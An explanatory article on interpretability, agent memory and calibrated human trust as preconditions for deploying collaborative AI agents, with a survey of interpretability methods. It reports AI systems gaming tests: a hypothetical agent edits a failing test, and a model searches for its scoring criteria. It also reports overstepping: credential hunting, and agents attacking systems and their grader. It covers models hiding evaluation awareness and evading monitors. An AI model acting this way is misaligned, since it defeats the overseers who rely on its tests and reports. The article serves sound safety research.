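# Interpretability, Long-Term Memory and Human Trust as Conditions for Deploying Collaborative AI Agents

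## What is a collaborative AI agent, and what do the three conditions mean?

A collaborative AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps while sharing the work with one or more people, who can direct, correct and interrupt it. Its steps include actions outside the conversation, such as running code, moving a meeting or paying an invoice. Some agents now work this way for weeks or months. Many researchers hold that three conditions should be in place before people rely on such agents: interpretability (a way to find out why an agent acts as it does), long-term memory that stays accurate, and human trust that matches what the agent deserves.

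### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. Engineers turn it into an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool accepts. The model writes its reasoning and then a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Suppose a user asks why last night's analysis crashed. The agent might open the error log, read that a data file is missing, find the file under a new name, correct the script and run it again before reporting back.

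*Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It contrasts them with workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses each next step. This helps when the number of steps is hard to predict, but it also lets errors compound. Developers therefore often limit how many times the loop can run and add checkpoints where the agent waits for a person.

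Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the loop into a formula. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as the contents of a file, and chooses an action:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

Here Q is the task, mₜ is whatever the agent has retrieved from its memory, and π, the policy, is the rule that turns these inputs into an action. In practice, the language model serves as the policy. The action changes the environment, a new observation follows, and the next round begins. Research on memory concerns mₜ, and interpretability concerns π. Hu and colleagues leave out any reasoning that happens inside π before an action. The formula also has no term for the person affected by the action.

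At each step, a model can use only the text that fits into its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. When a session ends, the model loses access to that text, and the model itself is the same as before. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." The agent therefore loses the conversation, the half-finished plan, the reason a first attempt failed and the exception that somebody granted in passing. Its effects on the outside world remain, such as edited code or a placed order. Without some further record, an agent can return to a calendar it rearranged the day before and have no information about why.

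### What agents do in late 2026

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how chatbots that answered in a single pass gave way to models that reason at length, then to agents that call tools, and then to agents with a lasting workspace of files, browsers, calendars, logs and permissions. The newest models can do a great deal of work in such a setting. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind both names designed three working electronic devices from scratch before its release in November. It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

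Companies also sell agents for everyday errands. Meta's Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails and plan trips*. OpenAI's "dots" schedules meetings, arranges travel and debugs computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In November 2026, Newsroom America relayed Google's announcement of a mode that lets its Gemini assistant call businesses and complete purchases under a spending cap.

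The evaluation group METR uses a "time horizon" to measure how long a job such a system can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. METR's tasks are also self-contained problems, mostly in software, that a newly hired expert could start without background. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, as does nearly all the work of an agent that serves the same people for half a year.

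### Six months in a research group

Imagine a university group of five people who study river sediment. In January they ask an agent to keep their analysis code working, run the shared calendar and order supplies. The lab manager sets one rule: any order above €500 needs the manager's approval. The agent works until the end of June, in several hundred separate sessions.

In February, one of the automated tests that check the group's code begins to fail. The agent edits the test, everything passes, and the agent tells the group's postdoc that it has corrected an outdated test. The postdoc can see what changed, but not whether the agent found the test to be wrong or changed it because that was the quickest way to get a passing result. If the agent was taking a shortcut, somebody should review every change it has made since January; otherwise, nothing more needs to be done. Interpretability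 matters here because the edit looks the same in both cases.

The agent's memory causes an error in May. In March, the manager had raised the approval limit to €2,000 for one grant only, until the end of April, and the agent saved the note "approval limit now €2,000". In May, in a session that contains nothing of the March conversation, the agent retrieves the note and places an order for €1,800 without asking anyone. It has followed the note correctly, but the note leaves out the grant and the end date.

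By June the agent has arranged about three hundred meetings without a mistake, and the manager now approves its requests at a glance. One request is for a €4,000 centrifuge that cannot hold the group's sample tubes, and the manager approves it. The agent has proved reliable only at scheduling, but the manager has come to trust it with buying equipment too.

### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour, mainly by studying its internal computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. Anyone who has the model's files can record the exact activations that produced the February edit. The numbers are unlabelled, so most of the field's work is turning them into statements that a person can understand and test.

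The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, is much easier to read. On hard tasks it is also part of how the model does the work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a forum post, covers 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer with no written reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people roughly three minutes. For GPT-5, an older model that METR tested with tools and written reasoning, the corresponding figure is about two hours and 17 minutes. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that long tasks lead models to do much of their reasoning in text that people can inspect. That may not last, because the length of task that models can handle without written reasoning has doubled about every year since 2019. Even when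 a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the text can omit something that influenced that answer.

Explaining an action to a user is a separate problem. If the postdoc asks why the test changed, the agent generates its reply afterwards for that reader, and the reply can be brief and clear but wrong about the cause. An account of the agent's activations might be correct about the cause but meaningless to a sediment researcher deciding whether to keep the edit. Researchers can test such an account by altering an activation and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, but testing an explanation for users means checking whether people who read it make better decisions.

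### Long-term memory and persistent state

Long-term memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can use in another. A simple example is Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which gives Claude a directory where it can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Hu and colleagues point out that one store can serve as both short-term and long-term memory, depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it. They also distinguish agent memory from the older practice of letting a model look things up in a fixed collection of documents. An agent's memory grows out of its own actions and their results, so the agent's mistakes can end up in it.

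Persistent state is everything an agent keeps between sessions that can affect its later actions, including permissions and open commitments as well as memories. In the sediment group, it includes the agent's access to the purchasing account, a nightly job it has scheduled, and its promise to a supplier to confirm an order by Friday. If the manager deleted all the agent's notes, the agent could still spend money. The model may be unable to access some of this state directly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps passwords and access tokens for outside services in a separate vault, and another program uses them on the agent's behalf.

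A long context window is different from both. It lets a model read more at once, perhaps a whole month of the group's messages, but a program still has to put the right text in the window at the start of every session. When the text grows too long, the older part is usually replaced with a summary. Anthropic's engineers warn that such choices can be irreversible and that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Their system therefore keeps a complete log of events outside the window and retrieves parts of it on request. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event.

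A log like that would have preserved the manager's exact words from March, but also the original €500 rule and every other instruction since January, without marking which were still in force in May. Besides storage, agents need methods for selecting, revising and retrieving what they have stored, which are a separate subject.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The terms for the third condition, human trust, come from older research on automation and on organizations. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews work on how people use autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which deals with colleagues and managers, defines it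 as a "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor them.

So one definition makes trust an attitude and the other an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile them with the example of a car's navigation system. The driver thinks the system will probably get the car there on time (the attitude) and is therefore willing to take the suggested route (the intention). Lee and See treat trust as the attitude and distinguish it from reliance, which is the behaviour of actually taking the route. The distinction matters in practice because people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust. The manager who approved the centrifuge may have trusted the agent a great deal, or may just have had forty other messages to answer, and the purchasing records would look the same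 in both cases.

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, the extent to which it does what people depend on it to do. Mayer and colleagues studied how people judge each other's trustworthiness and found three recurring grounds. Ability is competence in a particular domain. They stress that this domain may be narrow, since an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that the trusting person accepts.

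These grounds do not fit software neatly, and Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom people perceive as acting of their own will. For machines, Lee and See use a parallel set of performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it operates, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it accordingly. The February edit raised a question about process that good performance could not answer. Lee and See also cite research on personal relationships in which trust based only on reliability was more fragile than trust based on an understanding of the other person's motives.

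Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from two things that resemble it, predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news and keep it to themselves. People can also cooperate without trust if outside controls remove the risk. For example, if a purchasing system blocked every order above €500, the sediment group could work with an agent on orders even if they did not trust it at all.

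Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual trustworthiness on the task at hand. When trust exceeds what the system can do, people tend to misuse it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. With agents, this error is called overreliance, which means accepting an output or action that one should have rejected, as in the centrifuge example. When trust falls short, people leave good tools unused, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

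Besides a correct average level of trust, Lee and See require resolution and specificity. Resolution is the degree to which differences in capability produce matching differences in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust follows a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. METR's results for GPT-5 show why specificity matters for agents. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gave it even odds on every one of those tasks would have been badly wrong about two-thirds of them.

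## Why might an agent need all three before people rely on it?

The argument for requiring interpretability, accurate memory and calibrated trust combines ideas from research on AI deception, on teamwork between people and machines, and on automation. It has four premises:

1. Behavioural tests cannot separate a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only when someone is testing it.
2. Evidence about the model's internal computation can separate them, and no other evidence is good enough.
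3. People and agents who work together for weeks need a shared history, and an agent has one only if its memory is accurate.
4. Delegation brings a benefit only if people delegate the right things, which requires trust that matches what the agent can do.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that an agent must meet all three conditions before people rely on it. Critics mostly dispute the second premise, because a person can accept that tests miss some problems and still doubt that looking inside the model would reveal them.

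### What a passed test shows

Suppose a model is one of two kinds. A sound model (G) behaves well everywhere. A test-wise model (T) behaves well whenever it recognises a test and takes harmful shortcuts otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the odds between them after a model passes a test:

P(G | pass) / P(T | pass) = [P(pass | G) / P(pass | T)] × [P(G) / P(T)]

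If both kinds always pass, the first bracket equals 1 and the odds stay the same, however many passes there are.

Real models may be worse at spotting tests. If a test-wise model fails the one test in ten that it doesn't recognise, its chance of passing 50 independent tests is about 0.5%, so 50 passes make the odds that a model is sound nearly 200 times higher. The premise is therefore strongest when models recognise almost every test, or when the tests are so alike that recognising one means recognising them all.

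Models sometimes recognise tests without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. They used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Someone reading only the model's output would have missed this. The finding does not show that the model behaved worse when it thought nobody was testing it.

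The best-known argument for interpretability as the remedy is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to finding a terrorist by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should depend on them. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

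An interpretability scan is useful only if the model has not learned to pass it. Machine-learning researchers similarly keep a "test set" of data out of training, because a model's score on examples it has trained on is misleadingly high. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a test set for alignment, so he advises developers to be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability readings. Repeatedly scanning a model and adjusting its training after each scan would also make the scans less reliable, though more slowly.

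Amodei's essay is mainly about systems more powerful than those of 2025. He thought such systems, equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and wrote that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He also wrote that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. This is a weaker claim than saying every agent must pass a scan before it runs.

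### The 2027 target

Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on October 19, 2026, all the company's recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, now include evidence from interpretability. In the same update, Anthropic retired the roadmap's alignment goal while it considers which goals work best. None of the current goals repeats the 2027 target.

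In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how models work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so there is more need to examine their internal computation. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

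Amodei's view of the timing has changed too. In 2025 he described AI progress as driven by forces too powerful to stop, and hoped that interpretability would win a race against it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

### What joint work requires

Mark Stefik, a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, approached the subject from the study of teamwork. Stefik (2023), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI*, a draft that he later revised, starts from ten challenges that Gary Klein and colleagues set out in 2004. A machine that is to be a good teammate must:

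- maintain common ground
- model the task and its teammates
- predict its teammates and be predictable
- accept direction
- make its current state obvious
- communicate its status and intentions
- negotiate goals
- plan jointly
- manage attention
- manage the costs of coordination

Common ground is a shared understanding of what the participants are doing, along with an expectation that they will repair misunderstandings when they find them. Stefik illustrates it with a technician who spends several phone calls trying to find out why black fluid is dripping into a customer's wood stove. The technician then visits the house and finds a fishing weight attached to the damper. The customer had put it there to stop the damper clinking, and had not mentioned it because nobody had asked.

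In the stove example, one party never shared the important fact. The sediment group's manager did share the terms of the higher approval limit, but the agent left them out of its note. Stefik does not list memory separately, but an agent that repairs a misunderstanding in one session and loses the correction before the next has not maintained common ground.

Stefik warns that people will continue to distrust AIs that cannot collaborate, and that relying on them could be dangerous. But his requirements concern what teammates can observe and predict about one another, and a machine could meet all ten without anyone understanding its activations. They support the premise about shared history and part of the case for calibrated trust, but not the demand for interpretability. His judgment that AI systems still fell short of the ten challenges also dates from 2023, before today's agents went on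 sale.

One reason to develop these abilities before deployment is that they may be hard to add later. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Gal and Grosz (2022) review early research on collaboration and report that designers had to build agents for collaboration explicitly, because the necessary abilities "could not be patched on". Today's agents are a partial exception, since their developers often take a general-purpose model and add memory through the harness. Experiments are needed to determine how well that works.

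### Delegating the right things

The premise about delegation is close to arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an agent does a task correctly, B the benefit if it does, and L the loss if it does not. Letting the agent act unchecked is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (B + L)

Suppose arranging a meeting saves the lab manager €5 worth of time and a mistake costs €20. The agent needs to be right more than 80% of the time for its savings to outweigh its mistakes. If choosing a centrifuge saves €50 worth of time but the wrong one wastes €4,000, the agent needs to be right almost 99% of the time. An agent that is right 95% of the time on both tasks should arrange the meetings by itself but not choose the centrifuge.

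The formula shows why one general level of trust in an agent causes errors, but it applies to what people do, not how they feel. A purchasing system that sent every large order to a second person could produce the right decision even if the manager trusted the agent far too much. The premise strictly requires only appropriate reliance. Calibrated trust is one way to get it, and probably the main one where nobody has written a rule in advance.

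### How the conditions depend on each other

Memory complicates any claim that an agent is safe. A developer might show that a model behaves well in single sessions that start with an empty memory, but in the formula from Hu and colleagues, the agent's action also depends on what it has retrieved from memory. An agent with 200 stored notes that retrieves five at a time has about 2.5 billion possible selections. Most would not change its behaviour, but no developer can test them all, and the notes do not exist until people start using the agent. Errors can also carry over from one session to the next, as with the note about the approval limit. An agent with six months of real history may also find it easier to recognise a test that gives it an empty or implausible past.

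Explaining an action then means finding the stored record behind it. If somebody asked why the agent ordered €1,800 of supplies in May, a perfect account of the model's computation might show that it found the price acceptable because it was under a €2,000 limit, but this would not reveal the mistake. The group would also need the note's provenance, the record of where the note came from and how it was changed, which would lead back to the March conversation. An engineer could test whether the note mattered by rerunning the May session without it to see if the agent still placed the order.

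Calibrated trust depends on a track record, but a track record is limited evidence. If an agent has arranged 300 meetings without a mistake, a common statistical rule puts its error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This estimate holds only if the next meeting is like the others and the agent hasn't changed, so the manager can't use it to judge how the agent would handle a task involving centrifuges.

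Updates are a further difficulty. Gal and Grosz describe research showing that new data can improve a system's average performance while lowering the trust of people for whom its predictions no longer work. If a company replaced the model behind the sediment group's agent in April, the agent's record from January to March would be that of a different system. A large change to the agent's memory could have a similar effect.

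People should not rely on an agent until their trust in it is calibrated, but they need to watch it work to calibrate that trust. Their trust therefore cannot be fully calibrated before they first use the agent. The practical solution is to start with supervised, low-stakes tasks and widen the agent's role as evidence comes in, so that people can calibrate their trust before giving it each new kind of task.

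### Four senses of "precondition"

The word "precondition" has at least four senses, so people can agree that interpretability is a precondition for agents and still mean different things. The premises support some of these senses better than others.

| Precondition for | What happens without it | Support in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The agent does the job badly | Shared history (3) and delegation (4) |
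| Safety | The risk of serious harm is too high | The limits of tests (1) and the need for internal evidence (2) |
| Justified trust | People have no good reason to rely on the agent, even if it is safe | The limits of tests (1) and delegation (4) |
| Legal permission | The law forbids the use | None of the four; it depends on the law |

Safety and justified trust are easy to confuse, but an agent can be safe even if nobody can show that it is. Interpretability would not make such an agent safer, but it would give people a reason to use it. OpenAI's statement that observability may be required for safe deployment is a claim about safety rather than justified trust. Shared history also affects safety once an agent can do damage by acting on a bad memory, as it can when it spends money.

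Amodei's essay gives mortgage decisions as an example of the legal sense. The law requires them to be explainable, so lenders cannot use a model whose decisions nobody can explain. In the United States, for instance, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons. Such a rule does not cover an agent that repairs code or books meetings. Amodei also opposed making companies scan their models, at least at that stage, because it was unclear what such a law should require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. But the five principles he proposes there for legislation do not include interpretability. They are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

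### Medicines and colleagues

People rely on many things they do not understand. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Evidence that these drugs worked was enough to justify using them. London adds that medical theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, so demanding an explanation can lead people to favour a plausible story over a measured result. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor similarly argues that what matters is reliable performance under real conditions.

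The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a different view the same year, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models simple enough to read directly. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

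Nobody has built a model that can repair code and run a calendar and that people can also read like a list of rules, so following Rudin's advice would mostly mean keeping agents away from high-stakes decisions. Her warning about explanations still applies, because an interpretability tool's description of an opaque model can also be wrong.

London's comparison with drugs is hard to extend to agents, because a drug does not behave differently in a clinical trial, but a model might if it detects that it is being tested. London also wanted to limit AI systems to the specific tasks on which researchers had validated them. That works for software that reads one kind of scan, but not for a general agent whose owners give it new tasks every week.

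The comparison with colleagues avoids the second problem, since colleagues also take on new tasks and, like models, can behave better when watched. But colleagues have reputations and careers to lose, and they have much in common with the people judging them. A flaw in a popular model is also present in every copy, whereas a colleague's bad habits affect only that person's work. London's argument is therefore strongest for an agent with a narrow, well-tested job and weakens as the job widens.

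### Would interpretability find a deceptive model?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the field is unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. He says its tools miss things and introduce errors, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check their results against. Evidence of deception might be convincing, but failing to find any proves little, because nobody knows how much of a model one must understand to rule deception out. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools cannot read it. Nanda thinks behavioural tests have equally serious problems, but that critics of those tests have not held interpretability to the same standard.

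His team accordingly moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress, as Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply adjusting the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

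Nanda still recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect checks. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. Together they miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Reading the model's activations can therefore be valuable even if it is no more accurate than a test, as long as it fails in different cases.

This is a good reply to the second premise as written. Internal evidence has not been shown to reliably distinguish sound models from those that are merely good at passing tests. But the case for using it as an additional check has become stronger since 2025, because monitoring a model's chain of thought has become a weaker alternative. In 2025, Nanda considered such monitoring an easier option than interpretability for early powerful systems. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning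 reveals less to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

### Limits instead of understanding

Another option is to restrict what an agent can do. If the university's purchasing system had enforced the approval limit, the agent could not have placed the May order, whatever was in its notes. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of a program, would let the postdoc undo the February edit even if no one knew why it was made. For tasks like these, permissions and reversible actions can remove much of the need for interpretability and some of the need for trust.

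Limiting an agent to reversible actions has drawbacks. The agent cannot send a confidential file to a supplier, because nobody can take the file back. Reversing an action also requires someone to notice the problem in time, and a wrong result can appear in a published paper months before anyone finds the faulty edit that caused it.

Capable agents may also get around their restrictions. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a group of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable group with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Restrictions therefore become a poorer substitute as an agent gains broader access and stronger hacking skills.

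### Which premises survive

The premise about delegation holds almost entirely, as long as it concerns reliance and not only trust. The premise about shared history holds for long projects, mainly because an agent needs that history to be useful, although people can keep some of it themselves in a project file. An agent needs very little shared history to rename a folder of photographs.

Testing has limits, but their importance depends on how often models recognise tests and whether they then act differently. The premise that only internal evidence is enough is the weakest of the four. It fails for narrow jobs with firm limits and reversible results, where ordinary tests and controls may suffice. It is most plausible for agents that have wide permissions and could do serious, irreversible harm. For those agents, Nanda's objection does not make deployment safer. If people need reliable internal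 evidence and researchers cannot yet provide it, the argument supports keeping the agents' permissions narrow until they can.

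## How can researchers read what a model is computing?

Internal evidence comes from a model's activations, and researchers have five main methods for reading them, listed here in order of development.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation, and one property chosen in advance | A score for that property | Anything nobody thought to look for |
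| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active "features", each with a strength | Concepts missing from its fixed dictionary |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, one output and the features active in between | A diagram of how the features contributed to the output | What the model would do on other prompts |
| Activation oracle (December 2025) | One or more activations, and a question | An answer in words | Whether the answer is a guess |
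| Natural language autoencoder (May 2026) | An activation | A description a few short paragraphs long | Which details of the description are made up |

Researchers treat an activation as an arrow with thousands of coordinates, and many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions. Finding a concept's direction in an activation shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Researchers test this with a method called steering, in which they add the direction to the activations or subtract it while the model runs and see whether the behaviour changes.

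### Probes

A probe measures one property that researchers choose in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a simple way to build one. Researchers gave the model two nearly identical sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and subtracted one from the other to get a direction that should represent being tested.

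Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the two sentences produced (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2). The probe is their difference, (2, 0, −2). One way to score a new activation is to subtract the average activation from it and measure how closely the remainder's direction matches the probe's, on a scale from −1 to 1. A remainder of (1, 0, −1) points in the same direction as the probe and scores 1, while (1, 0, 1) is at right angles to it and scores 0.

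Running probes takes so little computation that Anthropic did it on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The weakness is that two sentences can differ in more ways than the researchers intended. Outside researchers found that the direction for testing versus conversation may also make a model friendlier and chattier, and Anthropic's experiments supported this. A high score might therefore reflect the tone of a conversation and have little to do with testing.

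### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks an activation into parts, and nobody has to choose the parts beforehand. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as possible:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, training minimises

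‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, the network could use a little of every feature, which would make each one hard to interpret.

The features have no names, so a person or another model labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic describes using such features to search training transcripts for problems. One transcript stood out because a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model was looking through the file system for its scoring criteria.

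Researchers cannot tell from a feature's label how it affects behaviour. In another session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched for them in the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. The model kept to ordinary methods when researchers weakened this feature, but strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model then tended to stop and refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the risky action and a sense that it is bad.

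A feature can also track something closely without being essential to the model's task. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Some features responded very strongly to one particular name, but the model still got 98% of the test sentences right after Munigety switched off fifteen of them together. Those fifteen accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary of features, so most of the information was elsewhere. Much larger models may differ, but the result is a good reason to test features by intervening on them.

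Finally, the dictionary can lack a feature for the concept researchers are looking for. Anthropic tried and failed to use sparse autoencoders to detect when Mythos 5 was representing that its work would be graded. Either no feature for this existed or the labelling procedure missed it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features contributed to one particular output. For each active feature, researchers estimate

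contribution ≈ f × (∂y / ∂f)

where f is the feature's strength, y is the model's score for the output, and the fraction is the amount by which y would change if the feature were slightly stronger. If a feature has a strength of 4 and each extra unit raises the score by 0.5, its contribution is about 2. Similar estimates between earlier and later features supply the arrows of the graph.

These estimates come from very small changes, and a large change can have a different effect. Moderately strengthening some features in Mythos Preview made a bad action more common, but strengthening them further made it rarer. A graph also leaves out whatever the sparse autoencoder missed. Each graph covers only one output, so a graph of the sediment group's February edit might show why the agent changed that test, but not whether it usually takes shortcuts.

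### Activation oracles

Earlier methods produce scores or features that a researcher has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations directly. A researcher can give it an activation from another copy of the model and ask, for instance, whether the text that copy was processing was a positive review.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder symbols in the question and add the activation to the oracle's own activations at those positions:

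h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation under study and h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so activations from different sources enter the oracle at a comparable size. The oracle then writes an answer as usual.

The team trained its oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after the activation. They then tested the oracles on models with hidden information. In one test, 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of three such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best method that used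 only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. On the third, a clever prompt still worked better than reading activations.

An oracle does not show how the model reached its result. It has also not learned to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it often answers even when its confidence is low. The question can also suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether a model was treating the user as Russian, "yes" may be a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles of their own and found that simple rewording moved the scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. One of their oracles, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently invented an explanation involving memorable brand names.

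### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. They can train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without known answers, because they can check its written descriptions against the activation itself. If a second model can rebuild the activation from a description alone, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

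An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token (a word or part of a word), and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, has only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description but not the original text or the activation. A final calculation converts the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original activation. In the versions for Claude models that the team evaluated, the activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

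Both copies train to reduce the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that description. The average is over many activations from a large body of text.

Training from scratch fails because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on worked examples. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at each cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 read the passage and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. So the first descriptions are one model's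 guesses about what another might be computing. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists through the rest of training.

The main stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. One step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several for each one.
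2. The reconstructor turns every description back into an activation.
3. Each description earns a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², so a smaller error means a higher reward.
4. The verbalizer's weights shift to make the better descriptions more likely.
5. The reconstructor's weights shift to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

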